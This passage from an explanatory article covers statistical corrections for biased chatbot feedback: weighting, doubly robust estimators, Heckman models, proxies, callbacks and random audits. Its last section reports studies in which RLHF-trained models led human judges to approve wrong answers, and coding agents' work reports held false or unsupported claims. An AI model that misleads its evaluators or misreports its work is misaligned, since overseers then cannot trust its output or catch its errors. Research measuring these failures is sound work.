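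Analysts often address this by truncating the weights, which means setting a floor under the estimated probabilities. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a survey of researchers and reweights it to match everyone contacted, with response probabilities limited to between 2% and 98%. Ranges like this are common for surveys, but a 2% floor would seriously distort estimates from chat feedback, where 2% may be above the average response rate. In pattern 1, it would halve the weight of every coding rating. The normalised estimate would fall to 63%, five points below the true value, while the typical chance error would shrink only from 3.5 points to 3.1.

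Truncation therefore accepts some bias to reduce random error. This trade gets worse as data accumulate. With a hundred times as many conversations, the random error would be about 0.3 points with or without the floor, but the bias would still be five points. A company with many ratings should set its floor very low, and one with few might reasonably set it higher. A company could also drop the rare cases, but its estimate would then describe a narrower population.

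Dagdoug and Haziza note that most surveys have a few hardcore nonrespondents, people who never respond, and a chat product probably has a great many. If the company cannot distinguish them from other users in its records, the estimate is accurate for them only if they are as satisfied as similar users who do respond. The company could add each user's past rating habits to x, which would make it more plausible that feedback is missing at random. But habitual non-raters would then have an estimated probability of responding close to zero, and their weights would be unusably large.

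### Adding a prediction of the opinion

Weighting discards what the company could guess about silent users from their conversations. Let m(x) be a predicted chance that the user is satisfied. The doubly robust estimator averages the following quantity over all conversations:

m(x) + R × (Y − m(x)) / p(x).

It starts with a prediction for everyone, then uses the weighted ratings to correct the predictions' errors. To see why it is called doubly robust, let p\*(x) be the true response probability and μ(x) the true satisfaction rate among conversations with the same x. If feedback is missing at random, the formula's average for those conversations is m + (p\*/p) × (μ − m), which differs from the truth by

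(m − μ) × (1 − p\*/p).

The error is zero if either the predictions (m = μ) or the response probabilities (p = p\*) are right. When both are slightly wrong, the errors multiply. A prediction that is 10 points too high, combined with a response probability that is 10% too high, gives an error of about 0.9 points.

Suppose the company predicts 70% satisfaction for every conversation in pattern 1, which is too low for coding and too high for advice. The predictions add up to 7,000 satisfied users. The 60 coding ratings include 6 more approvals than predicted, which adds 6/0.01 = 600. The 200 advice ratings include 40 fewer, which subtracts 40/0.05 = 800. This gives the correct total, 6,800. If the company instead correctly predicts 80% and 50% but wrongly assumes that 2.6% of users respond on both topics, the ratings match the predictions, so the correction is zero and the total is again 6,800.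 If it makes both mistakes, it gets 57%, the same as the raw ratings.

Good predictions also improve precision, because the large weights apply only to the prediction errors, which are then small. A language model that grades every conversation can supply these predictions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) combines such grades with human ratings of a subset in this way. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does the same with a model that imitates different kinds of raters. Even if the model's grades are inaccurate, for example too high for long answers, the final estimate will still be right on average if the response probabilities are accurate.

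Zeng and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on OpenAssistant, a collection of messages that people had scored for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. The researchers hid some of the scores, with probabilities that depended on recorded features, and tried to recover the averages across all 81,937 messages. The averages of the remaining scores were wrong, and their confidence intervals missed the true values. The doubly robust estimates came closer. But their intervals were too narrow when calculated as if every message were independent, because messages from the same conversation resemble each other. The interval for humour missed the true average. The experiment shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but because the researchers made the assumption true by design, it cannot show whether the assumption holds for real users.

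### Weights in the reward model's loss

A company usually wants to train on the ratings as well as calculate an average from them. The same weights apply. Let ℓ be the loss on one rating, which for a choice between two answers is the −log σ term from ordinary reward-model training. Weighted training minimises

(1/N) Σ R × ℓ / p(x).

The three-line argument above still works with ℓ in place of Y, so this sum equals, on average, the loss the company would have calculated if every user had responded. In pattern 1, each coding rating influences the reward model five times as much as each advice rating. Extreme weights are a practical problem here too, because a single rating with weight 1,000 can dominate a training step.

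The argument holds only when feedback records disapproval as well as approval, so it does not cover hearts or copied answers. Wang and colleagues applied standard weighting to simulated data that recorded only approval, treating every answer without positive feedback as disliked. The reward model's predictions improved on one dataset, got worse on another and barely changed on a third.

### Which population should the weights restore?

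So far the target has been the average conversation, but heavy users dominate that average. Suppose that the 6,000 coding conversations come from 100 programmers with 60 conversations each, and the 4,000 advice conversations from 1,000 other people with four each. Satisfaction is still 80% for coding and 50% for advice. Average satisfaction is 68% across conversations but only 53% across users, because most users came for advice.

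The company estimates the second figure by dividing each rating's weight by the number of conversations the user had. It could also try to estimate the figure for the adult public. That figure is 51% if 2% of adults are programmers, compared with 9% of this product's users, and if non-users would react like users of the same kind.

| Target population | Weight of a coding rating | Weight of an advice rating | Estimated satisfaction |
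|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 20 | 68% |
| Users | 1.7 | 5 | 53% |
| Adult public | 0.4 | 5.4 | 51% |

All three estimates use the same 260 ratings, and each is correct for its own population. A coding rating counts five times as much as an advice rating in the first row and a third as much in the second. For some purposes, the choice of population is clear. A company that wants to know how much of its computing power goes to useful answers should count conversations, and one that wants to predict how many subscribers will leave should count users.

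For training, the choice is partly a value judgement. Counting conversations gives each programmer as much influence over the next model as 15 advice seekers. One argument for this is that programmers rely on the product more. An argument against it is that an assistant used by hundreds of millions of people should not mainly reflect the tastes of its heaviest users. Zeng and colleagues give every interaction equal weight, a common default in this kind of work.

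The public is also much harder to represent than the other two populations. People who have never used the assistant have no chance of appearing in its logs, so positivity fails, and the 51% figure depends entirely on the guess that they resemble current users. None of the three targets includes the people whom a refusal protects. All three also concern answers the earlier model wrote, so estimating the quality of a new model's answers requires further weights.

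### Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems have the same problem, and researchers have tested corrections on them for about a decade. People mostly watch films they expect to like and rate those they have watched, so the ratings skew high. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) proposed treating a missing rating like the missing outcome of a patient who did not receive a drug, and weighting each observed rating by the inverse of its probability of being observed.

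They first ran a simulation in which they knew every rating. They filled in a table of 944 users and 1,683 films, revealed 5% of the entries, favoring high ratings, and used those to compare several sets of predictions. One set had a true average error of 0.10 stars and another had 0.03. The errors estimated from the unweighted ratings were 0.01 and 0.17 respectively, so a company relying on them would have picked the worse system. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

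They then tested weighting on two real datasets in which people had also rated randomly assigned items, which provided an unbiased test. The first contains over 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen, plus ratings of ten random songs by each of 5,400 users. Weighting reduced the mean squared error on the random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. For the second dataset, 290 online workers looked for a coat in a mock shop, then each rated 24 coats they had explored and 16 random ones. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

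The smaller gain is more relevant to a chat company. For the coats, the researchers estimated the response probabilities by logistic regression on recorded features, such as the shopper's age group and the type of coat, which a company can do with its own logs. For the songs, they let the probability depend on the rating itself:

P(R=1 | rating = r) = P(rating = r | R=1) × P(R=1) / P(rating = r).

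The denominator is the share of r-star opinions among all songs, including those that nobody chose to rate. The researchers needed 5% of the random ratings, or about 2,700, to estimate it. The most impressive result therefore depended on a small random sample, and it does not show that logged features would have been enough. Later work still relies on such samples. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024), for example, sets aside 5% of the random song ratings and 20% of the random coat ratings to estimate the probabilities.

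*A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) applied weighting to groups of songs instead of single songs. With 25 groups, the mean squared error fell from 2.56 to 1.08, but a measure of ranking quality rose only from 0.746 to 0.751. In simulations with mild selection, the unweighted system ranked slightly better. Weighting evidently corrected the overall level of the predicted ratings far more than their order. This result is less encouraging for reward models, because only the gaps between their scores matter.

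The method also depends on a good model of who responds. Schnabel and colleagues found in simulations that weighting beat the unweighted approach even with quite poor estimates, and that estimated probabilities sometimes worked better than the true ones because they adjust for chance imbalances in the sample. But Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025), in *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders*, showed that a common shortcut does harm. Many systems assume that the chance of seeing feedback on an item grows steadily with the amount of feedback it already has, so they penalise the most popular items heavily, even though some are popular because they are good. With a formula that levels off for well-known items, their system recommended a much wider range of films without losing accuracy. A chat company that assumed frequently praised kinds of answers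 were merely more visible could likewise penalise good answers too heavily.

### The assumption that the logs cannot test

A company can use its own data to check whether the response model predicts who gives feedback, whether the weights add up to the number of conversations, and whether the weighted ratings have the same mix of topics and languages as the full logs. None of these checks shows whether feedback is missing at random, because that depends on the opinions of users who gave no feedback.

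In pattern 2, dissatisfied users respond three times as often as satisfied ones on the same topic. The company would find response rates of 1.4% for coding and 4% for advice. Both rates are correct, the weights add up to 10,000, and the weighted mix of topics matches the true mix. But the estimate is 48/0.014 + 40/0.04 = 4,429 satisfied users, or 44%, when the truth is 68%. Morandi and Viswanathan found the same contrast in simulations that used GPT-4's scores as stand-ins for users' opinions. Weighting by topic was off by 0.2 points when only the topic affected who responded, and by 25 points when dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

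## What can be recovered when the opinion itself decides who responds?

Weighting by topic leaves the estimate for pattern 2 at 44%, 24 points below the true value, because it cannot correct for how opinion affects who responds within each topic. To close the rest of the gap, the company needs either outside knowledge of how users respond or a different kind of data.

### Two counts and three unknowns

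For the 6,000 coding conversations, the company knows the number of approvals (A = 48) and disapprovals (D = 36). It wants to know q, the share of satisfied users. If satisfied users respond at rate r, dissatisfied users respond at rate κr, and the expected counts are

A = 6,000 × q × r

D = 6,000 × (1 − q) × κr.

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns (q, r and κ). The number of silent users doesn't help, because it is just 6,000 minus the other two counts. Every row of this table predicts exactly 48 approvals and 36 disapprovals:

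| Response ratio κ | Satisfied users (q) | Response rate, satisfied | Response rate, dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 31% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 57% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 (the truth) | 80% | 1% | 3% |

The true row fits the data no better than the other two. This would still hold with a million times as many conversations, because all the counts would grow in proportion. In statistical terms, q is not identified. The counts establish only that at least 48 coding users were satisfied and at least 36 were not.

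Knowing any one of the three unknowns would settle the other two. Suppose the company somehow knows that κ is 3. Dividing the disapprovals by 3 gives the number it would have received if dissatisfied users had responded as rarely as satisfied ones, so

q = A / (A + D/κ).

For coding this is 48 / (48 + 12) = 80%, and for advice it is 40 / (40 + 40) = 50%. Weighting the two topics by their number of conversations gives 68%, the true figure. The company has to correct each topic separately because advice users of either opinion respond twice as often as coding users. Pooling the topics and dividing all 156 disapprovals by 3 would give 63%.

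More elaborate models do not make up for the missing equation. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved this in general in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. They take any fitted model in which responding depends on the opinion and separate its predictions about the recorded answers from those about the missing ones. Only the predictions about recorded answers affect how well the model fits, so they keep those and replace the rest with what missing at random would imply. In this example, that means silent users resemble responders on the same topic. For pattern 2, a model with κ = 3 puts satisfaction among silent coding users at 80% and its counterpart puts it at 57%, yet both predict the same ratings. A statistical test can therefore find that opinions drive responses only by assuming the form of the model.

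### Borrowing beliefs about the feedback button

If κ has to come from outside the ratings, it might be estimated from general experience with feedback buttons. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this idea on UltraFeedback, a public collection in which GPT-4 scored four models' answers to each prompt from 1 to 10. They counted users as satisfied if the score was 7 or more, which was true of 62.5%, and sorted the prompts into 18 topics. For each topic, they randomly drew a response rate for satisfied users between 2% and 12%, and a κ between 1 and 10, with low values of κ more likely. About 17% of the simulated users responded, compared with the 0.5% to 5% they cite for real products.

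They then tried to recover the 62.5% from the simulated ratings. Five of their seven methods were Bayesian models, which start from a range of plausible values for each unknown (the prior) and give more weight to the values that best predict the data.

| Method | Estimate (true value: 62.5%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 26% | none given |
| Inverse probability weighting by topic | 38% | none given |
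| Bayesian, opinion has no effect on responding within a topic | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Bayesian, same two response rates for every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Bayesian, same response rates and same satisfaction for every topic | 37% | 19% to 59% |
| Bayesian, separate response rates per topic, vague prior | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| Bayesian, separate response rates per topic, specific prior | 55% | 38% to 72% |

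The model that gave 85% relied on the false assumption that the same two response rates applied to all 18 topics. That assumption leaves fewer unknowns than counts, so the model has a definite answer, and its narrow interval makes that answer look very certain. In pattern 2 the error would be obvious, because matching all four counts with shared response rates would require 107% of coding users to be satisfied.

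The successful model assumed that satisfied users probably respond to feedback buttons between 4% and 11% of the time (central value 7%) and that κ is probably between 1.4 and 4.6 (central value 2.5). The researchers deliberately gave it no specific assumption about satisfaction. In 50 repetitions with newly drawn response behaviour, its interval contained the true value every time, while the interval from the model that ignored opinion never did.

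That record is less impressive than it sounds because the intervals were typically 40 points wide and the central estimate was too low in 45 of the 50 repetitions. Every repetition also used the same prior and true satisfaction rate, and drew response behaviour from the same distributions. The repetitions therefore show that the method withstands chance variation in who responds, but they do not test how it performs when the prior beliefs are wrong.

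The beliefs also suited the simulation well. The central response rate of 7% is the average of the range the simulator drew from, and the researchers say they calibrated it on the simulator's own history. The match matters because approvals depend on q × r, so a belief about r is indirectly a belief about q. A company that applied the 7% figure to the coding ratings in pattern 2 would calculate from the 48 approvals that 686 users, or 11%, were satisfied, when the true share is 80%.

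Morandi and Viswanathan recommend that each company set the central values from its own dashboard. The dashboard shows approvals and disapprovals per conversation, and converting these into response rates requires guessing what share of users are satisfied. They suggest assuming half. In pattern 2, approvals make up 0.88% of conversations, so r is 1.76% under this assumption. Dividing the approvals by 1.76% then returns the assumed 50%. Under the same assumption, κ is 156/88, or about 1.8, which gives 57%.

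The researchers deny that this is circular, because any plausible guess at satisfaction implies a κ within the range the prior allows. But a prior that wide leaves open most of what the company wants to know. If a dashboard shows two disapprovals per approval, for example, guesses of 30% and 70% satisfaction imply κ of 0.9 and 4.7. A prior that allows both values of κ also allows both satisfaction rates, and more ratings of the same kind would not narrow the range much.

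Their results for different strengths of bias show when the method is worth using. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

| Largest κ in the simulation | Plain average | Weighting by topic | Specific prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (opinion has no effect) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When opinion had no effect on responding, the method corrected for a bias that did not exist and did five times worse than the plain average. When opinion had a strong effect, the method did far better than the alternatives, even at ratios well above those it assumed. A company with good reason to think that annoyed users respond more would benefit from using the method. These figures cover only the 51% of conversations that the researchers could sort into topics.

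The researchers also warn about a common way to choose between models, which is to hide part of the data and prefer the model that best predicts it from the rest. By this measure, the successful model and the one that ignored opinion were practically tied, although the first missed the true satisfaction rate by 8 points and the second by 26. Both accurately predicted how many ratings would arrive and how many would be approving. They differed only in their estimates for silent users, which the check cannot test. The model with shared response rates did fail the check because it predicted the counts badly. The check can therefore rule out assumptions that conflict with the ratings, but it cannot distinguish between assumptions that reproduce them. The researchers advise testing any correction on simulated data with a known answer.

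As evidence from a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan cite a system described in *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025). Reportedly, 34% of its ratings were approving, and the corrected estimate of true quality was 83%. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. This is a company's account of its own system, and Morandi and Viswanathan leave confirmation on a labelled production system to future work.

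### Varying the button at random

Instead of assuming a value for κ, a company could try to learn about it by changing how it asks for feedback. The economist James Heckman developed the standard model for this in the 1970s. In a version for yes-or-no opinions, a user

responds if a + b × z + u > 0

is satisfied if c + e > 0.

Here z is 1 if the user sees a larger feedback button and 0 otherwise. The terms u and e are personal differences in willingness to respond and in satisfaction. The model assumes that u and e follow bell curves and may be correlated. A correlation of zero means that opinion has no effect on responding. The two button sizes give the company four counts, enough to determine the four unknowns (a, b, c and the correlation).

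The larger button must affect whether people respond without affecting what they think of the answer. Researchers call such a variable an instrument. Bailey (2024), in *Randomized Response Instruments*, recommends creating one by randomly varying a survey feature that changes the response rate. A chat company could easily do this with the size, colour or position of a button. A pop-up that interrupts people's work would be a poor choice because it could also lower their satisfaction.

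Even with a perfect instrument, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed bell curves. Suppose another 6,000 coding users, chosen at random, see a larger button, and 80% of them are satisfied, as before. The table shows two ways they might react.

| Button | Approvals | Disapprovals | Share approving | Estimate from Heckman's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 48 | 36 | 57% | |
| Larger, doubles both groups' response rates | 96 | 72 | 57% | 57% |
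| Larger, adds two percentage points to both groups' response rates | 144 | 60 | 71% | about 98% |

If the larger button doubles both response rates, the share of approvals stays the same, and the model estimates that opinion has no effect on responding. If it instead raises both rates by two percentage points, the share rises, and the model extends that trend to the point where everyone responds. The model's satisfaction estimate is off by about 20 points in each case, in opposite directions, although the button never affected anyone's satisfaction. Without the bell curves, there are five unknowns (satisfaction, plus two response rates for each button) and only four counts.

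A Norwegian survey let researchers check Heckman's model against the truth. For *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) worked with the national statistics office to invite a random sample of adults to a survey about the first Covid lockdown. They offered each person a chance, from zero to 10%, of receiving a card worth $110. Participation was 46% without an incentive and 52% with the highest ones. Among participants with no incentive, 7.5% had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those with high incentives. Because the incentives were randomly assigned, this difference was evidence that people's circumstances affected whether they took part. A chat company could run the same test, but as the doubled response rates show, finding no difference would not prove that its ratings were unbiased.

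Government records showed whether each person invited had a job, including those who never took part. Before the lockdown, 57% of those invited had jobs, while the unweighted average among participants was 65%. Heckman's model raised the estimate to 83%, more than tripling the error. In the high-incentive group, ordinary weighting by age, gender, schooling and immigration status also increased the error in the estimated rate of job loss, from 2.1 points to 4.6.

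Heckman's model failed because people stayed out of the survey for different reasons. The incentives mostly attracted people with jobs, so the model predicted that those who still stayed out were even more likely to work. Only about half of them had jobs. Many had probably never seen the invitation. Reminders reached some people like this, and 55% of the group they brought in were employed. Dutz and colleagues therefore built a model that distinguishes people who never saw the invitation from those who saw it and declined. It did better, estimating average monthly earnings after the lockdown at between $2,342 and $3,546, a range that included the true figure of $2,981. But its range for earnings before the lockdown started at $4,171, about $1,100 above the true figure. It also relied on survey staff's judgement that 40% of people never saw the invitation.

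Chat users may be equally mixed. Some never notice the feedback button, and others notice it but don't bother to use it. A larger button would mainly reach the first group, while a message explaining why feedback matters might persuade the second. A company that varied only one of these could make the same mistake as the Norwegian model, and it would also have to extrapolate much further. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey in which randomly assigned incentives and reminders raised the response rate from 1.9% to about 4.5%. These rates are close to those of chat products, and the relative increase is large, but more than 95% of people still did not respond.

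### Finding a recorded proxy for opinion

A company could also use a variable that it records for every conversation and that is related to the user's opinion. Statisticians call this a shadow variable if, among users with the same opinion and the same recorded characteristics, it is unrelated to who responds. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015) gives the example of homeowners who decline to tell a survey what their home is worth. The original purchase price is related to the current value but may have no separate effect on whether they answer. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Handling Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) notes that some statisticians call such a variable a "nonresponse instrument", although its role is the reverse of an instrument's in Heckman's model, because it has to be related to the opinion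 and not directly to responding.

Copying could serve as a proxy for satisfaction with code. Suppose that 75% of satisfied coding users copy the answer and 25% of dissatisfied ones do. If copying has no separate connection with responding, the company will find about these shares among the users who approved and disapproved. Its logs also show that 65% of all coding users copied the answer. Only one mix of satisfied and dissatisfied users produces that figure:

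q = (share copying among all users − share among disapprovers) / (share among approvers − share among disapprovers)

= (65% − 25%) / (75% − 25%) = 80%.

The company recovers the true value without knowing κ. In effect, it learns from the ratings how copying relates to opinion, then uses copying to estimate the opinions of users who didn't rate.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that copying is linked to responding only through the user's opinion. Suppose users who copy are twice as likely to respond as others with the same opinion, perhaps because the copy button sits next to the thumbs. The company will then find that 86% of the approvers who responded and 40% of the disapprovers who responded copied the answer, and the formula will give 55%. The company can't detect this problem from the ratings, because it can't tell from them how often satisfied users who didn't respond copied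 the answer.

A proxy also has to be strongly related to opinion. With only 48 approvals and 36 disapprovals, chance alone would typically put the 80% estimate off by about 10 points. If 55% of satisfied users and 45% of dissatisfied ones copied the answer, the typical error would be about 60 points, making the estimate useless. A yes-or-no proxy has too few values to recover a full distribution of five-star ratings.

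*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes using a model's predictions as the proxy. When the predictions aren't informative enough to determine the answer, the method gives a range, which narrows as the predictions track opinion more closely. A chat company could have a language model grade every conversation. Users never see the grade, so it cannot influence them directly. But a grader that favours long answers would break the rule if long answers also discouraged people from scrolling down to the button. The company could reduce this problem by comparing only answers of similar length. The grades would also need to track users' opinions closely, and models have so far been poor at detecting silent dissatisfaction from users' messages.

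### Asking more than once

Survey organisations often recontact people who do not answer. In the 2018 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, interviewers made up to about 30 attempts. The continuum of resistance is an old idea that the most reluctant responders can stand in for people who never respond. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) similarly extrapolates from early responders to late ones, and then to those who never respond. The Norwegian data partly support the idea, because the employment rate of people who answered after the last reminder was between those of early responders and non-participants. But Miao, Li and Sun (2021), in *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data*, describe the evidence from other surveys as conflicting.

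Miao and colleagues also show that asking users for feedback a second time is not enough by itself. With two requests and a yes-or-no opinion, the company has four counts, the approvals and disapprovals from each round. But there are five unknowns, which are overall satisfaction and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users in each round. Miao and colleagues supply the missing condition by assuming that opinion affects the odds of responding equally in both rounds. The odds are the chance of responding divided by the chance of staying silent. If dissatisfied users have three times the odds of satisfied users in the first round, they must also have three times the odds in the second. The overall response rate can differ between rounds, and the method does not assume any bell curves.

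This works because some of the people most willing to respond do so at the first request, leaving fewer of them for the second. Suppose that 30% of satisfied users respond to each request, and that dissatisfied users have three times the odds of responding, so 56% of them do. A larger share of the dissatisfied has then answered before the second request, and the number of disapprovals per approval falls by more than a third between rounds. The size of the fall indicates how strongly opinion affects responding.

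At chatbot response rates, the fall is very small. If the coding users in pattern 2 received a second request and responded at the same rates, the company would expect 47.5 approvals and 34.9 disapprovals, after 48 and 36 in the first round. Disapprovals per approval would fall from 0.75 to 0.735. If opinion had no effect on responding and only 57% of users were satisfied, the ratio would stay at 0.75. The company would therefore have to distinguish 80% satisfaction from 57% by a 2% difference in this ratio. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, it would need roughly 150,000 ratings per round. A large company could collect that many, but the assumption would have to hold with similar precision. If annoyed users calmed down slightly and κ fell by 2% between the requests, the change would be as large as the difference the company was trying to detect.

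Miao and colleagues consider their assumption most plausible when the requests come close together and the reason for staying silent, such as embarrassment about an answer, does not change. This assumption can't be tested with the data the method uses. The opinion also has to stay the same. Dutz and colleagues make a similar assumption and consider it reasonable for facts such as past earnings, but less so for attitudes. A user who liked some code on Monday may find a bug in it before a second request arrives on Tuesday.

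## What about faults that users do not notice?

Some users find a bug only after they have praised the code, and many never find it. This leads to ascertainment bias, because users who miss an error may sincerely approve of a wrong answer. The corrections so far estimate what users who gave no feedback think of their answers, so they do not address this bias.

### Fewer complaints, more errors

Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's 10,000 answers contain an error, users notice 60% of the errors, and everyone who notices one complains. (This example ignores complaints about correct answers.) The company then releases a new model whose answers are more polished and more often wrong.

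| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Share of errors that users notice | 60% | 30% | |
| Complaints | 600 | 360 | −40% |
| Errors without a complaint | 400 | 840 | +110% |

The company sees only the complaints, so it would conclude that the new model was much better.

Inverse probability weighting does not correct for errors that users fail to notice. Even if the other 9,640 users all pressed thumbs-up, leaving no opinions missing, every weight would be 1 and the estimated error rate would be 3.6%, although the true rate is 12%. Dividing the complaints by the share of errors that users notice would work, since 360 / 0.3 = 1,200, but the company does not know that share. It would receive the same 360 complaints if there were 600 errors and users noticed 60% of them, or if there were 3,600 and users noticed 10%. Reusing the old model's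 60% would give an estimate of 600 errors, half the true number. Some errors, such as an invented citation that nobody looks up, have almost no chance of drawing a complaint, so there are few or no complaints to weight.

### Verification bias

Studies of screening tests have the same problem. Patients with a worrying scan usually get a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, but patients with a normal scan usually do not. Researchers who study only the patients with biopsies therefore see few of the cancers that the scan missed. This is called verification bias, and the standard correction comes from Begg and Greenes (1983).

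Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those turn out to have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have the disease. The scan flagged 50 of the 55 confirmed cases, so it seems to catch 91% of them. But the 5 missed cases came from only a tenth of the patients with normal scans. The Begg-Greenes method assumes that, within each group, patients without a biopsy have the disease as often as patients with one. The estimated number of cases is then

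100 × 50/75 + 400 × 5/40 = 67 + 50 = 117.

The scan flagged 67 of these, or 57%.

The assumption fails if doctors chose those 40 patients because of other symptoms. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the results are biased when information other than the test result influences who gets the definitive examination. A chat company can avoid this bias by choosing at random which answers to check.

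For a chatbot, a complaint corresponds to the abnormal scan and an auditor's careful check to the biopsy. Let N be the number of answers and C the number of complaints. If auditors find errors in a share a of the complaints they check, and in a share b of a random sample of the other answers, then

estimated errors = C × a + (N − C) × b.

Suppose that every complaint about the new model is justified (a = 1) and that auditors check 500 of the 9,640 answers without a complaint. They should find about 44 errors, which gives

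360 + 9,640 × 44/500 = 360 + 848 = 1,208.

The company estimates that about 12% of answers contain errors and that users noticed only about 30% of those errors. This method still uses weighting, because each error in the sample represents about 19 answers. The weighting works because the company set the chance of an audit, and that chance does not depend on whether anyone noticed the error. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested a similar design in simulations of algorithms that flag patients in health records. Reviewers checked every flagged patient and a sample of the rest. Ignoring the unequal checking rates produced substantial bias, and weighting for them removed it.

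An audit of 500 answers has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. That easily rules out an error rate of 3.6%, but it cannot show that the new model is worse than the old one, whose rate was 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need to check roughly 2,000 answers from each model.

Rare faults are even harder to measure. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one missed case instead of two would raise the share of cases that the scan seems to catch from 77% to 87%. They also re-examined a study of a cervical cancer test that had found no missed cases and reported a corrected figure of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%. If 10 of the 9,640 answers contained dangerous medical advice, a random sample of 500 would include none of them 59% of the time.

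### How often people miss errors

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it found them in 63%. Of the conversations with failures, 79% had no overt sign of a problem from the user, and the failure was clearly visible in only 12%. But some of the users who gave no sign probably noticed the failure. In the most common kind of invisible failure, the user left abruptly. When the researchers had newer models answer 2,000 of the prompts, the failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. But no real user read the new answers, so this is weak evidence about what people would notice.

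The share of failures that users point out also depends heavily on the user. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 86% of failures were invisible among the least fluent AI users, compared with 22% among highly fluent ones. Each visible failure therefore represents about seven failures in the first group and about 1.3 in the second. Some of this gap may arise because fluent users are more willing to push back.

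Experiments can separate noticing a fault from reporting it, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and ask every participant for a verdict. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that models wrote before and after reinforcement learning. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after reading the model's argument for one of them. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. The table shows how often people approved of wrong answers.

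| Task | What training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | High scores from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena choices | 47% | 70% |
| Reading | High scores from a reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41% | 65% |
| Code | Passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

After training, the incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on them and still made more mistakes.

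In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found flaws in the training setup that probably exaggerated the effect. The software cut the passages so short that at least 86% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the passages at all. Training could therefore only teach the model to sound right. When they fixed these problems for the first setup in the table and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human judgements or rerun the code experiment, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes errors harder to notice. But the critique does not affect the finding that, even before this training, people with a few minutes to check approved of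 30% to 47% of wrong answers.

People also miss many errors in code written by agents, which edit files and run commands themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026, *Looks Fine to Me*) gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, yet they found and fixed only 28 of 71 defects. For 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

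Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. The fix rate also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a single noticing rate would not correct the bias in complaints about code. The fix rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results.

Developers are probably less careful in everyday work than in a laboratory. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. In another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code.

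When an agent works alone for a long time, its user may see little more than its final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of reports that users had challenged, one agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong place. The user found out because the original request still showed conflicts.

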